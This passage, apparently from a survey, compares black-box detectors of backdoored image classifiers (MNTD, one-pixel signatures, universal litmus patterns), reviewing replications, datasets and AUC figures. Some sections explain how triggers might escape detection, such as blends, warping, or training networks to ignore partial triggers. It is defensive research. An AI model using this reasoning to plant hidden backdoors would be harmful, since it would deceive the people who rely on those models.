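Other researchers have mostly confirmed the original results when they stayed close to the original conditions. Qiu and colleagues ran the released code with its own settings and got an AUC of about 96% for patches on CIFAR-10, slightly above the published figure. But the AUC fell to 50% when they trained the clean target models for eight passes over the data instead of four.

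MNTD also worked on malware classifiers, which its inventors had not tried. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a paper on backdoors in these classifiers, it had an average AUC of 91.9% against the stealthiest version of an existing attack. Without query tuning the average was 80.0%, so tuning helped here too. The researchers assumed that the defender knows which features of a program an attacker can alter without breaking it. This knowledge makes the invented triggers more realistic.

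The results were much worse in a public competition at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, which Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe. The organisers made the backdoors deliberately hard to find. They started from clean networks, added the backdoor by further training, and penalised differences from ordinary clean networks. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that merely resembled its trigger. Entrants had to rank networks for digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100. The AUCs on the test networks were:

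| Detector | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Winning entry | 99.98 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 |
| MNTD | 63.4 |
| ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons | 62.9 |

A careless implementation is an unlikely explanation, because three of the six people who wrote the MNTD paper also helped write the competition paper. MNTD also had labelled examples of the same kinds of backdoor to train on. An organiser confirmed that the baseline used all of them, in a reply to ildefons (2022) in the competition forum thread *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*.

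There were only 1,000 such examples, 250 for each of the four data sources, compared with 4,096 in the original experiments. Having fewer examples probably made MNTD somewhat less accurate. But Xu and colleagues had good results with 256 shadow models on their small networks, so the harder backdoors and larger networks probably account for much of the fall.

In another track of the competition, the organisers ran three detectors, including MNTD, on digit networks with standard backdoors. The best of the three had an AUC of 94.1%, so MNTD scored no higher than that, on a task where Xu and colleagues had reported over 99.7%. MNTD had at most 200 backdoored networks to learn from in this track.

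In the final round, on digit networks that a competitor had designed to evade detection, MNTD fell to 49.8%, while two teams still reached 100%. The winners of the main detection track and one of these two teams examined the networks' weights directly. Their success shows that the backdoors MNTD missed were detectable, but not that a defender with only black-box access could have done as well.

*Model X-ray* reports the most damaging comparison for MNTD, because most of its attacks were published ones that nobody had adapted to fool MNTD. The team ran the released MNTD code against seven attacks on each of four combinations of dataset and network, comparing 20 backdoored models per attack with 20 clean ones. MNTD's average AUC was 60.3% on CIFAR-10, 57.2% on traffic signs, 58.2% on CIFAR-100 and 52.7% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Neural Cleanse averaged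 between 76.8% and 89.0% on the same models.

With so few models, each score is imprecise. A detector that guessed at random would score between about 32% and 68% in 95% of such tests, and 25 of MNTD's 28 scores fall in that range. The averages are slightly above chance, so MNTD may have picked up a faint signal, but one far too weak to be useful.

*Model X-ray* attributes the failure to a mismatch between the attacks used for the shadow models and those in the target models, but its own results suggest another cause. Three of the seven attacks use triggers that change from image to image, which jumbo learning does not produce, while the other four use fixed triggers. MNTD averaged about 57% on each group. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 52.5% against the fixed visible patch of Gu and colleagues, the kind of backdoor it should detect best.

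A difference in how the models were built or trained is a better explanation, because it would affect familiar and unfamiliar attacks alike. It would also fit what Qiu and colleagues found when they changed only the length of training. *Model X-ray* promotes a rival method, so its results call for some caution, but its respectable scores for Neural Cleanse suggest that the team did not run every competitor badly.

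Their results for other attack goals also conflict with the original results. When each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had its own target, MNTD scored 46.6%, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 98.62% for all-to-all attacks on the same dataset. The later test used only ten models per attack goal, but sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*BadBone* (2026) presents an attack on pretrained image networks that users adapt by adding a learned pattern to the inputs. In its tests, MNTD assigned high backdoor probabilities to one type of backdoored network and lower ones to two others.

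## What is a one-pixel signature, and how does it expose a backdoor?

MNTD tunes its queries on the shadow models, so the queries can overfit to how the defender built those models. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, use queries that need no tuning. Every model with a given image size gets the same black images with a single pixel lit. The outputs fill one map per class, which records how high a single pixel can push the probability of that class. A meta-classifier then learns to tell the maps of backdoored models from those of clean ones.

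In *ArcGen*, a paper on a later black-box detector, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) count the one-pixel signature among methods with hand-designed rules. They argue that learned queries such as MNTD's avoid human biases.

### Computing the signature

The procedure starts from a default image, normally all black.

1. Set one pixel to each possible brightness in turn, leaving the rest of the image black, and send each version to the model.
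2. For each class, keep the highest probability that any of these versions produced.
3. Return the pixel to black and repeat with the next pixel, until every pixel has had its turn.

As a formula, the entry for class k at pixel (i, j) is

S_k(i, j) = max over v of p(y = k | I with pixel (i, j) set to v)

where I is the default image and v runs over the brightness values from 0 to 1. A digit classifier yields ten maps of 28 by 28 entries, or 7,840 numbers, compared with the 100 numbers that MNTD reads.

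Suppose a model sorts 2-by-2-pixel images into classes A and B, and each pixel can be black (0), grey (0.5) or white (1). On an all-black image, the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The probability of A then changes as follows, and B always gets the rest.

| Pixel changed | p(A), black | p(A), grey | p(A), white | Entry in map A | Entry in map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
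| Top right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The peak of 0.9 in map B might indicate a backdoor, because a single white pixel in the bottom-right corner switches the model's choice from A to B.

The abstract describes the signature in terms of the "largest change to the class prediction", but the formula stores the highest probability. In the example, the bottom-right pixel lowers the probability of A by 0.5, a larger change than any other pixel causes, but map A shows only 0.6 there, the value for the black image. With two classes, the probability of B rises by the same amount, so the change appears in map B. With ten classes, the same change could be spread over the nine other maps, raising each by less than 0.06.

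Storing the highest probability also sets a minimum for each map. Black is one of the values tried, so no entry can be lower than the probability of that class on the all-black image. If a model gives class 3 a probability of 0.9 on a black image, every entry in the map for class 3 is at least 0.9, even if no pixel makes any difference. Subtracting the black image's probabilities would remove this effect, but the algorithm printed in the paper computes them at the start and never uses them.

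Goldblum and colleagues describe the signature as a set of single-pixel changes to a collection of images, but the published method uses only one starting image.

### How many queries it takes

Huang and colleagues try 256 brightness values for each pixel in greyscale images. A model that classifies 28-by-28 images of digits therefore needs 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 queries, about 20,000 times as many as MNTD's ten. The number of classes doesn't affect this total, because each query returns the probabilities of all of them.

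At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, the number of queries rises to about 12.8 million. At 1,000 images per second, computing one model's signature would take about three and a half hours, and the defender also has to compute one for every shadow model. Huang and colleagues say a signature takes little computation, which is reasonable for small digit networks on the defender's own machine. A customer who can only reach a model through a paid or rate-limited service might find even 200,000 queries impractical.

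Trying fewer values reduces the number of queries in proportion. With 16 brightness levels, the digit model takes 12,544 queries and the larger one about 803,000, but this could miss a response that occurs only in a narrow range of brightness. Huang and colleagues say that fewer values can be used for colour images but do not say how many they used. They change a colour pixel's three channels together, which appears to mean that the pixel takes only shades of grey. If so, no query contains the yellow of the square that Gu and colleagues stuck on their stop sign.

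### Why a backdoor might leave a peak

The simplest case is a one-pixel trigger, such as the bright pixel in the bottom-right corner that Gu and colleagues used to backdoor digit classifiers. At most 0.09% of the images with this trigger did not receive the attacker's label. One of the signature's queries is this same pixel on a black background. If the backdoor also works without a digit in the image, the map for the target class should have a sharp peak in that corner.

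When the trigger is a larger patch, each query contains only a fragment of it. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer of their digit networks specialised in recognising the trigger. Such a filter multiplies the pixels by weights and adds up the results, so one lit pixel may partly activate it. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign networks, where the trigger appeared at many sizes and angles. In those networks, the neurons that responded only to the trigger were in the last convolutional layer. These neurons combine many earlier signals, so a fragment may not be enough to activate them.

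Huang and colleagues point out that about 1% of a network's neurons can be enough to activate a backdoor, and they describe lighting one pixel at a time as a black-box way to look for these neurons. But a backdoor can involve more neurons than that. Wang and colleagues also found that the top 1% of neurons were enough to cause the misclassification, yet they had to remove nearly 30% of the neurons in one layer of a traffic-sign network to disable its backdoor.

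To show how the signatures of clean and backdoored models differ, Huang and colleagues averaged the signatures in each group and reported the highest value in each average. They did this for MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes), German traffic signs in 43 classes, and ten classes of ImageNet photographs.

| Dataset | Peak, clean models | Peak, backdoored models |
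|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The backdoored models have the higher peak every time. Their signatures also vary more from pixel to pixel.

Some of these values can't have come from the printed formula. A ten-class model's probabilities on the black image add up to 1, so at least one class has a probability of 0.1 or more, and the floor keeps that class's map at 0.1 or above everywhere. Averaging over models doesn't change this, because the ten average maps still add up to at least 1 at every pixel. But both Fashion-MNIST peaks and the clean ImageNet peak are below 0.1. Huang and colleagues may have plotted changes from the black image, as the abstract suggests, or rescaled the values. The comparison between clean and backdoored models can still hold, but the peaks are not reliable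 as probabilities.

The ImageNet peak of 0.90 is puzzling for another reason. For an average of numbers between 0 and 1 to reach 0.90 at one pixel of one class map, at least 80% of the models must have a value of 0.5 or more at that same place. But Huang and colleagues inserted the triggers at random positions, so peaks that marked each model's trigger would mostly fall in different places and average out. (The problem disappears if they averaged each model's own highest value, which is not what the text describes.)

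A backdoored model may favour the target class on any nearly black image, whichever pixel is lit. Later detectors rely on a similar effect. *ProP* (2024) adds random noise inside each layer of a network, feeds in random inputs and counts how often each class comes out. Backdoored models classified nearly 100% of these inputs as the attacker's target class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) sends random vectors straight to a network's final layer and flags the model if one class gets an unusually high score. Both methods need access to the network's internals, so they don't directly test the one-pixel signature, but they do suggest that a backdoor can distort a model's outputs on inputs unrelated to the trigger.

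If this is what the signature detects, most of its 200,000 queries could be unnecessary. A defender could check by training a second meta-classifier on only the ten probabilities for the all-black image and comparing its accuracy with the full signature's. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison.

The one-pixel signature paper tried black, white and the average of the test images as the default image. It reports a high detection rate for both the black and average images, and uses black because it requires no data. But the test used one clean digit network and one backdoored network with a trigger in the upper-left corner, and two models are too few to establish a detection rate. The result also may not carry over to photographs, because digits have black backgrounds, while an all-black image is far from anything a network trained on photographs has seen.

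### The graphical-model argument

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. It treats the image as an undirected graphical model, a network of variables in which lines connect those that depend directly on each other. Each pixel is a variable, and so is the class label, which is connected to every pixel. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem allows the probability of a class to be written as a product over groups of pixels:

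p(y = k | I) = (1/Z) · Π φ_c(I_c, k)

Each group c is a maximal clique, meaning that its pixels are all connected to one another and no other pixel is connected to all of them. I_c stands for the values of those pixels, φ_c is a non-negative score for how well those values fit class k, and Z makes the class probabilities add up to 1.

Huang and colleagues then link the groups to a convolutional network by assuming that each filter acts as one φ_c and that the area it covers tends to match the corresponding group. Changing a single pixel has little effect if it belongs to a large group, because it shares many filters with its neighbours, and more effect if its groups are small. Comparing how the model responds to changes in neighbouring pixels should therefore reveal something about the groups.

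To make the comparison, let h_p(v) be the probability of class k when pixel p has brightness v and the rest of the image is black. The highest point of this curve is the signature entry S_p. For two neighbouring pixels p and q, the triangle inequality gives

|S_p − S_q| ≤ max over v of |h_p(v) − h_q(v)| ≤ S_p + S_q

(Huang and colleagues sum this over all pairs in a neighbourhood and omit the absolute value on the left. If the sum counts each pair in both orders, their left side is always zero.) If the entries are 0.9 and 0.3, the two curves must differ by at least 0.6 at some brightness. So a sharp step in the map proves that the model treats neighbouring pixels differently.

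Equal entries prove much less, because pixels with quite different curves can have the same entry. If one pixel raises the probability to 0.8 when it is dark grey, and its neighbour does so only when it is white, both entries are 0.8.

The factorisation is also not very informative without the assumption about filters, because any classifier that gives every class a positive probability fits the formula if a single group contains the whole image. The useful claim is that trained filters match small groups of dependent pixels, but the argument assumes this.

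The larger gap is that the derivation doesn't involve backdoors. It doesn't show that poisoned training makes a network more sensitive to single pixels, or that clean networks lack sharp steps. It explains only what a map measures near a black image, so experiments are needed to tell whether that measurement separates backdoored from clean models.

### The main experiment

Huang and colleagues trained their meta-classifier, an ordinary convolutional network, on the signatures of 300 clean and 300 backdoored models per dataset, and tested it on another 300 of each. For ImageNet they used 100 pairs for training and 100 for testing. They used random patches, which they call "vaccine" patterns, as triggers in the backdoored training models, and randomly chosen Fashion-MNIST pictures, or "virus" patterns, in the backdoored test models. A single model could have several triggers, at varying positions.

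The training and test models for each dataset had the same architecture. Results are the percentage of models each method classified correctly, and random guessing would get 50%.

| Dataset | Architecture | One-pixel signature | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5, a small early network | 95.72 | 60.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 94.59 | 63.16 |
| Traffic signs | Eight layers | 88.47 | 60.71 |
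| ImageNet, ten classes | ResNet-50, with 50 layers | 88.69 | 54.42 |

For MNIST, this amounts to about 26 mistakes on 600 models. The ImageNet figure comes from 200 models, so sampling error alone could move it by about four points either way. Huang and colleagues do not report missed backdoors and wrongly flagged clean models separately. Average accuracy on digit models was about 80% for architectures missing from the training set.

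Detection accuracy doesn't track the gap between clean and backdoored peaks. ImageNet had by far the largest gap (0.07 for clean models and 0.90 for backdoored ones), but the detector was less accurate there than on MNIST, where the peaks were 0.27 and 0.33. The meta-classifier must therefore rely on more than the height of the highest point. Huang and colleagues remark that complex datasets show smaller differences, which fits the accuracies but not the ImageNet peaks.

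The test triggers were clothing pictures, so the detector had not trained on the same patterns. The two kinds of trigger may still have looked similar, though. Huang and colleagues write that a trigger typically covers at most 3% of the image, which is 23 pixels on a 28-by-28 digit. A picture of a shoe has to shrink to less than 5 by 5 pixels to fit, and at that size it is hard to distinguish from a random patch. The test supports the claim that the detector works on unfamiliar small patches, but it included no blends or other whole-image triggers, which were part of MNTD's basic tests.

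### Was Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage?

Huang and colleagues claim an improvement of about 30 points over existing methods. Much of it could come from their choice of attack. The attack was probably one-to-one, although they never say so directly. They describe it as based on Gu and colleagues' single-target attack, which has only one source class. Later they treat the attack that sends every class to one target as an extension, and call it a variant of the one-to-one attack.

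Neural Cleanse's standard search looks for a patch that works on every source class, so a trigger that works on only one would put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues warned that such "partial" backdoors would be hard for it to detect. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they ran the standard search or the variant that checks each pair of classes.

The size of Neural Cleanse's handicap depends on how strictly the backdoors kept to one source class. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) describes a traffic-sign model in which the trigger sent 97% of images from the source class to the target, but only 12.1% of images from other classes. To achieve this, the attack added "covering" images to the training data, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Huang and colleagues mention no such images. Without them, a network might learn to react to the trigger on any background, which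 would have made the handicap smaller.

The triggers' appearance is a less likely reason for the low scores. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on squares of randomly coloured pixels, and it detected them in digit, traffic-sign and face-recognition models. It also detected triangular and checkerboard triggers on traffic signs. Several triggers for one target class don't necessarily defeat it either. When Wang and colleagues gave a traffic-sign model nine triggers in different places, a single search still found one of them.

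The scoring favours the one-pixel signature as well. Its meta-classifier learned from 600 labelled models of the right dataset and architecture (200 for ImageNet), whereas Neural Cleanse uses a fixed threshold and no example models. Low accuracy can result from a poor threshold or a poor ranking, and reporting AUC would have helped distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 92.43% for Neural Cleanse on digit models with ordinary patches. That figure is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 60.53%, but it suggests that Neural Cleanse can do far better on digits than Huang and colleagues' table implies.

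Huang and colleagues also do not report how many models they ran Neural Cleanse on. The number may have been small, since the scores of 60.53% and 63.16% match 23 and 24 out of 38, but averages over several runs could produce the same figures.

The other baseline was ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons. It scored 66.33% on traffic signs, the only dataset in the table with a result for ABS.

Huang and colleagues separately tested 100 models with all-to-all attacks. The one-pixel signature was right more than 95% of the time, while Neural Cleanse and ABS were right about 50% of the time. Neural Cleanse's failure is unsurprising, but the one-pixel signature's success suggests that it does not depend on a single class standing out. Huang and colleagues say that detection is even easier for attacks that send all classes to one target, the most common kind in this literature, but they give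 no figure.

### Fewer models, or one map at a time

Training a detector on one-pixel signatures takes few models, though each model must be queried many times. Huang and colleagues reduced the training set in steps of 25 pairs, each with one clean and one backdoored model, and averaged the results of 20 detectors at each size. On MNIST, 25 pairs gave about 95% accuracy. Fashion-MNIST needed 50 pairs for similar accuracy. On traffic signs, 175 pairs gave 87.31%, about a point less than the full 300.

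By comparison, Xu and colleagues reported good results for MNTD with 256 shadow models. MNTD uses the shadow models to learn both its queries and how to classify the outputs, which may be one reason it benefits from having more of them. Training 50 small digit classifiers is quick, and computing their signatures takes about 10 million queries in total, all on the defender's own computer.

Huang and colleagues then used each class map as a separate training example. A traffic-sign model therefore provides 43 examples instead of one, and 15 pairs of models provide 1,290. They report that with 15 pairs, the detector matched the accuracy it had previously reached with 300. With 100 pairs, it reached 97% on traffic signs, up from 88.47%. It reached 90% on ImageNet, but that gain of just over one point is within sampling error.

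The gain on traffic signs is surprising if the backdoor affects only the target class's map. In a single-target attack, 42 of a backdoored model's 43 maps belong to other classes, yet this scheme labels all of them "backdoored". Good accuracy would mean that those maps differ from clean ones too. A general bias towards the target class could cause this, since raising one class's probability on black images lowers the probabilities of the others, and with them the values in their maps.

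It is unclear whether the 97% counts maps or models. To classify a model, the defender has to combine the verdicts on its 43 maps, and Huang and colleagues do not say how they did so. If 97% is the share of maps classified correctly, it cannot be compared with the 88.47%, which is a share of models. A detector that reads one map at a time could in principle inspect models with different numbers of classes, provided the image size stays the same, whereas MNTD's meta-classifier needs a fixed number of outputs.

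### Triggers that one pixel might miss

All of these experiments used patches as triggers. If the signature works because one pixel partly activates the backdoor, other kinds of trigger should be harder to detect. The reasoning below is based on how the queries work, not on a test.

A one-pixel signature can miss a many-pixel trigger if the network responds only to the complete pattern. For example, a neuron might add up the nine pixels of a white 3-by-3 trigger, subtract 8 and output zero if the result is negative. The complete trigger then gives 1, but eight or fewer white pixels give 0. Without the subtraction, one pixel would produce a ninth of the full response and might leave a faint peak in the signature. An attacker can encourage the network to use such a threshold by training it to ignore incomplete triggers, much as Mazeika and colleagues did with near-copies of the trigger in their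 competition.

A blended trigger on a digit image covers all 784 pixels, so one lit pixel reproduces only a tiny part of it. The same is true of the sinusoidal attack that Yang and colleagues describe, which adds stripes across the image. WaNet, another attack they list, uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. Warping a black image leaves it black, and warping one with a single lit pixel only shifts or blurs that pixel, so none of the signature's queries contains a shape whose distortion the network could recognise.

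Backdoors restricted to one source class might also escape detection, because a black image with one bright pixel has none of that class's features. The high accuracy in the main experiment is evidence against this if the attack there really was one-to-one, but weaker evidence if the triggers also worked on other classes.

These predictions assume that the meta-classifier detects local sensitivity. If backdoored models instead favour the target class on almost any unnatural input, the signature could detect blended and warped triggers without containing any part of them. *ProP* found that outputs concentrated on the target class with five different attacks, although only after adding noise inside the network. Warped triggers would make a good test because a single lit pixel cannot reproduce any part of them, so a high detection rate would suggest a general preference for the target class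 rather than local sensitivity.

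## How do universal litmus patterns differ from the other two methods?

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues posted *Universal Litmus Patterns* in June 2019 and presented it in 2020 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Like MNTD, their method scores a model using learned queries, in this case at most ten optimised images called litmus patterns. It differs from MNTD mainly in its shadow models, which are fewer and more accurate but have much less varied backdoors.

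### Optimising the patterns

The defender starts with a collection of networks for one task, each labelled clean or backdoored. Every network receives the same M patterns, and a classifier reads the resulting logits (raw class scores). Gradient descent then adjusts the patterns and the classifier together to minimise

Σₙ L(h(g(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M))), cₙ) + λ · Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ is the n-th shadow model, cₙ is its label (1 for backdoored, 0 for clean), and z₁ to z_M are the patterns. The function g pools the logits into one vector, h turns that vector into a probability that the model has a backdoor, and L measures how far this probability is from the label.

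For g, Kolouri and colleagues join the logits end to end, so ten patterns and a traffic-sign model with 43 classes give 430 numbers. They tried keeping only the largest or the average logit for each class, which would leave 43 numbers, but this worked no better and sometimes worse. For h, they use a softmax classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the logits and converts it into a probability. MNTD's meta-classifier has an extra layer and can combine the outputs in more complicated ways.

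The second sum, which has no counterpart in MNTD, is a regulariser, a penalty on how the patterns look. R is the total variation of a pattern, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, it is 0.6, but reordering them as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 raises it to 1.8. The penalty therefore favours smooth areas over speckle, and λ sets how strongly.

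Some limit seems sensible, because ten colour patterns the size of CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 adjustable values, and Kolouri and colleagues optimised them on only 800 networks. But they do not report results without the penalty, so it is unclear how much it helps.

Kolouri and colleagues also apply dropout to the shadow models during the optimisation, switching off randomly chosen neurons so that the patterns have to work on many slightly different versions of each network. They intended this to make the patterns less dependent on the architecture, and possibly on the triggers.

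### The backdoors in the test

Every backdoored model in these experiments has one trigger, which makes the model classify images from one source class as one target class. Kolouri and colleagues made 20 small triggers by hand, 7 by 7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet and 5 by 5 for the other datasets. They used ten in the models used to optimise the patterns and the other ten in the test models. For traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the test models also had source-target class pairs that did not occur in training.

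*Universal Litmus Patterns* reports training 900 clean and 900 backdoored models on digits, with half of each used for testing. For CIFAR-10, it used 400 of each kind for training and 100 for testing. For traffic signs, it used 1,000 of each kind for each of two architectures, again split in half. For Tiny-ImageNet, it used 1,000 of each. The paper's code page recommends 1,000 of each for optimising the Tiny-ImageNet patterns and another 100 of each for testing.

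Keeping the triggers separate means the detector cannot simply have memorised them. However, the 500 backdoored test models for each traffic-sign architecture share only ten triggers, all of the same size and from the same hand-made set. Triggers vary much more in MNTD's tests, where Xu and colleagues drew a new random one for each model. The attacks are also strong, with an average success rate of at least 97% on every dataset. By default, Kolouri and colleagues used a 50% ratio of poisoned to clean images.

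### Results

The table gives the AUC in per cent for one, five and ten inputs. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet adds connections that skip layers. In each row, the training and test models share an architecture.

| Models | Random noise: 1 / 5 / 10 | Litmus patterns: 1 / 5 / 10 | Variant of Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, VGG-like | 94 / 90 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 100 | 94 |
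| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 62 / 68 / 59 | 68 / 99 / 100 | 59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 61 / 59 / 54 | 75 / 88 / 90 | 74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 56 / 55 / 58 | 55 / 96 / 96 | Not run |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 61 / 50 / 54 | 86 / 94 / 92 | Not run |

The noise column shows how much optimising the inputs helps, because the defender trains the same kind of classifier on logits from images with random pixel values. On every dataset except digits, noise scored at most 68% by this measure, while five litmus patterns scored between 88% and 99%. A single litmus pattern often wasn't enough, and on the ResNet traffic-sign models it did no better than noise. Going from five patterns to ten made little difference anywhere.

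A single noise image gave an AUC of 94% on digit models, so some backdoors change a network's output even on meaningless inputs. The AUC fell to 86% with ten noise images. More information should not hurt in itself, so either the classifier overfitted to the extra outputs or the single image happened to be a good one.

Noise images also needed heavy poisoning to work well. When Kolouri and colleagues lowered the ratio of poisoned to clean digit images to 1%, detection with five noise images dropped to almost 60%, while detection with five litmus patterns stayed above 95%.

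The AUC for five patterns on Tiny-ImageNet was 94%, lower than the accuracy of 95.8%. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, some backdoored models must have scored lower than most clean models, or some clean models higher than most backdoored ones.

Detection was also worse when the trigger size changed. Five patterns optimised on traffic-sign models with 7-by-7 triggers had an AUC of 83% on models with 5-by-5 triggers, and the reverse test gave 80%. When the sizes matched, the AUC was 88% or 96%, depending on the architecture. The change in size is small, and Kolouri and colleagues did not test blends or all-to-all attacks. Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), who introduced a more varied collection of over 3,000 clean and backdoored models in *Odyssey*, also point out that the published litmus-pattern models contain only one-to-one backdoors.

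Kolouri and colleagues tested their own variant of Neural Cleanse. It searches every pair of source and target classes for a trigger of known size and scores the model by the loss of the most successful pair. Searching by pair suits one-to-one backdoors, so the variant avoids one likely handicap that Neural Cleanse had in the one-pixel signature experiment. But it drops the original test for an abnormally small trigger, so its 59% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about Neural Cleanse itself.

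The variant is also slow, because 43 traffic-sign classes make 1,806 ordered pairs. It took about 30 minutes per model, roughly 90,000 times as long as litmus patterns, which took about 20 milliseconds. These times exclude training the shadow models.

In an independent 2025 test, Yang and colleagues confirmed that universal litmus patterns work under conditions like those in training. They applied litmus patterns and MNTD to traffic-sign models with the kind of backdoor that Gu and colleagues introduced. When the models used a simple convolutional architecture included in both detectors' training, every AUC was between 92% and 98%.

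### Why a few patterns might be enough

Kolouri and colleagues offer an intuition for why the patterns work. A convolutional network learns features of objects and responds to them almost regardless of where they appear. A backdoored network has learned the trigger as a key feature of the target class. Optimisation turns each pattern into a collage of many possible triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to respond to some part of it.

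This explanation is plausible for the small patches in these tests, but it cannot be complete. The noise images contained no triggers by design, yet they exposed most of the backdoored digit models. The backdoors were also supposed to work only on images of one source class, and a collage of triggers contains no such image. One could test the intuition by pasting the ten training triggers onto a plain image and using that as the query. If it did as well as a litmus pattern, that would support the intuition, but Kolouri and colleagues do not report such a test.

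### The three methods side by side

The next table compares the methods as their inventors tested them. The MNTD figures come from Xu and colleagues, and the one-pixel signature figures come from Huang and colleagues.

| | MNTD | One-pixel signature | Universal litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | Learned together with the meta-classifier | Exhaustive: each pixel in turn, at each brightness, on a black image | Learned together with the meta-classifier, with a penalty on roughness |
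| Queries per target model | 10 | 200,704 for a 28×28 grey image | 1, 5 or 10 |
| What the defender reads | Class probabilities (logits in the released code) | Highest probability of each class at each pixel | Logits |
| Numbers per ten-class model | 100 | 7,840 for a 28×28 image | 10, 50 or 100 |
| Shadow models for training | 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored | 300 of each (100 for ImageNet) | 400 to 500 of each (1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet on the code page) |
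| Backdoors in the shadow models | A new random patch or blend for each model | Random patches, sometimes several per model | Ten hand-made patches |
| Quality of the shadow models | Weak: 39.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 61.3% for target models | Same dataset and architecture as the target models | Similar to the target models: about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Data the defender needs | A small clean set, 2% of the full training set in the tests | Enough to train models like the target | Enough to train models like the target, or a ready-made collection of labelled models |

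The scores are hard to compare. Litmus patterns reached 99% on CIFAR-10 with five inputs, while MNTD reached 91.95% against patches. However, MNTD was trained on much weaker models and had to handle far more varied triggers. The one-pixel signature's 88.47% on traffic signs is an accuracy, not an AUC, and comes from a different network.

### Who has the data?

Optimising litmus patterns and inspecting a model with them require only models, but training those models requires images. Kolouri and colleagues state on their project page that the patterns are "trained only on models and not images", and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the method as needing no access to data. Both descriptions are accurate for the optimisation and the inspection.

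In the experiments, the shadow models were about as accurate as the target models. A customer who could train hundreds of such networks would have little reason to download one, so Qiu and colleagues' objection to the resources MNTD requires applies even more strongly to universal litmus patterns. The method makes more sense for a site that hosts many models for the same task, or for a user who can obtain a collection of them. Kolouri and colleagues have published their models for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, so users can obtain collections for those two tasks. MNTD is better suited to a customer with little data because Xu and colleagues tested it with shadow models that were clearly worse than their targets.

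### Learned queries against exhaustive ones

Inspecting a model with learned queries takes very little compute, and each query can contain whole shapes. Exhaustive probing can't be extended to shapes, because a 5-by-5 black-and-white patch has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patterns and 576 possible positions in a digit image. Trying every combination would take about 19 billion queries per model, so Huang and colleagues' method is limited to one pixel at a time.

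Learned queries depend on the shadow models they were trained on. An input that separates 400 clean networks from 400 backdoored ones may do so because of their particular triggers, training or architecture. The drop in AUC with a different trigger size is a mild example. Yang and colleagues found that the same learned queries produce quite different outputs in different architectures, which makes it harder for the classifier to recognise a backdoor in a new architecture.

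The one-pixel signature's fixed queries avoid this problem, but its meta-classifier can still overfit because it takes 7,840 numbers as input for each digit model and was trained on only 600 models.

A detector with fixed queries is also easier to update when researchers discover a new attack. A defender who uses one-pixel signatures can train some models with the attack, add their signatures to the stored ones and retrain the meta-classifier. With learned queries, the defender could keep the old inputs and retrain only the classifier, but those inputs might not reveal the new attack. Tuning the inputs again changes the outputs of every shadow model, so the defender has to keep all the models and rerun them.

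For a defender who has the model's weights, speed alone is no longer a strong reason to use learned queries. Yu and colleagues built a detector that sends no queries and looks for unusual weights in a network's final layer, which takes about a millisecond per model. It caught 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged two of 210 clean ones. They did not compare it with MNTD or litmus patterns, and they needed 160 clean and 864 backdoored example models to choose its settings. In a separate test without these examples, they looked for outliers in batches of mostly clean models. The detector found 51 of the 54 backdoored models in the batches with the most backdoors.

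## Do the detectors work on architectures they were not trained on?

A network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer does and how they connect. In the basic tests of MNTD, the one-pixel signature and universal litmus patterns, the target models had the same architecture as the shadow models. A defender can train matching shadow models for a downloaded model, because its files show the architecture, but has to train new ones for each new architecture. With a hosted model, the defender may not know the architecture. Xu and colleagues suggest that the defender could first infer it from the model's outputs, as Oh and colleagues did with digit classifiers. Xu and colleagues also tested whether MNTD works without this information.

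### The inventors' own tests

For this test, Xu and colleagues used classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs in ImageNet photographs. For each of six architectures, they trained the meta-classifier on shadow models of the other five, then tested it on 16 clean and 16 backdoored models of that architecture. The defender had 10% of the 20,000 training images instead of the usual 2%, because ImageNet networks are harder to train.

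| Held-out architecture | MNTD's AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.98 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.84 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.03 |
| MobileNet v2 | 87.89 |
| GoogLeNet | 85.94 |

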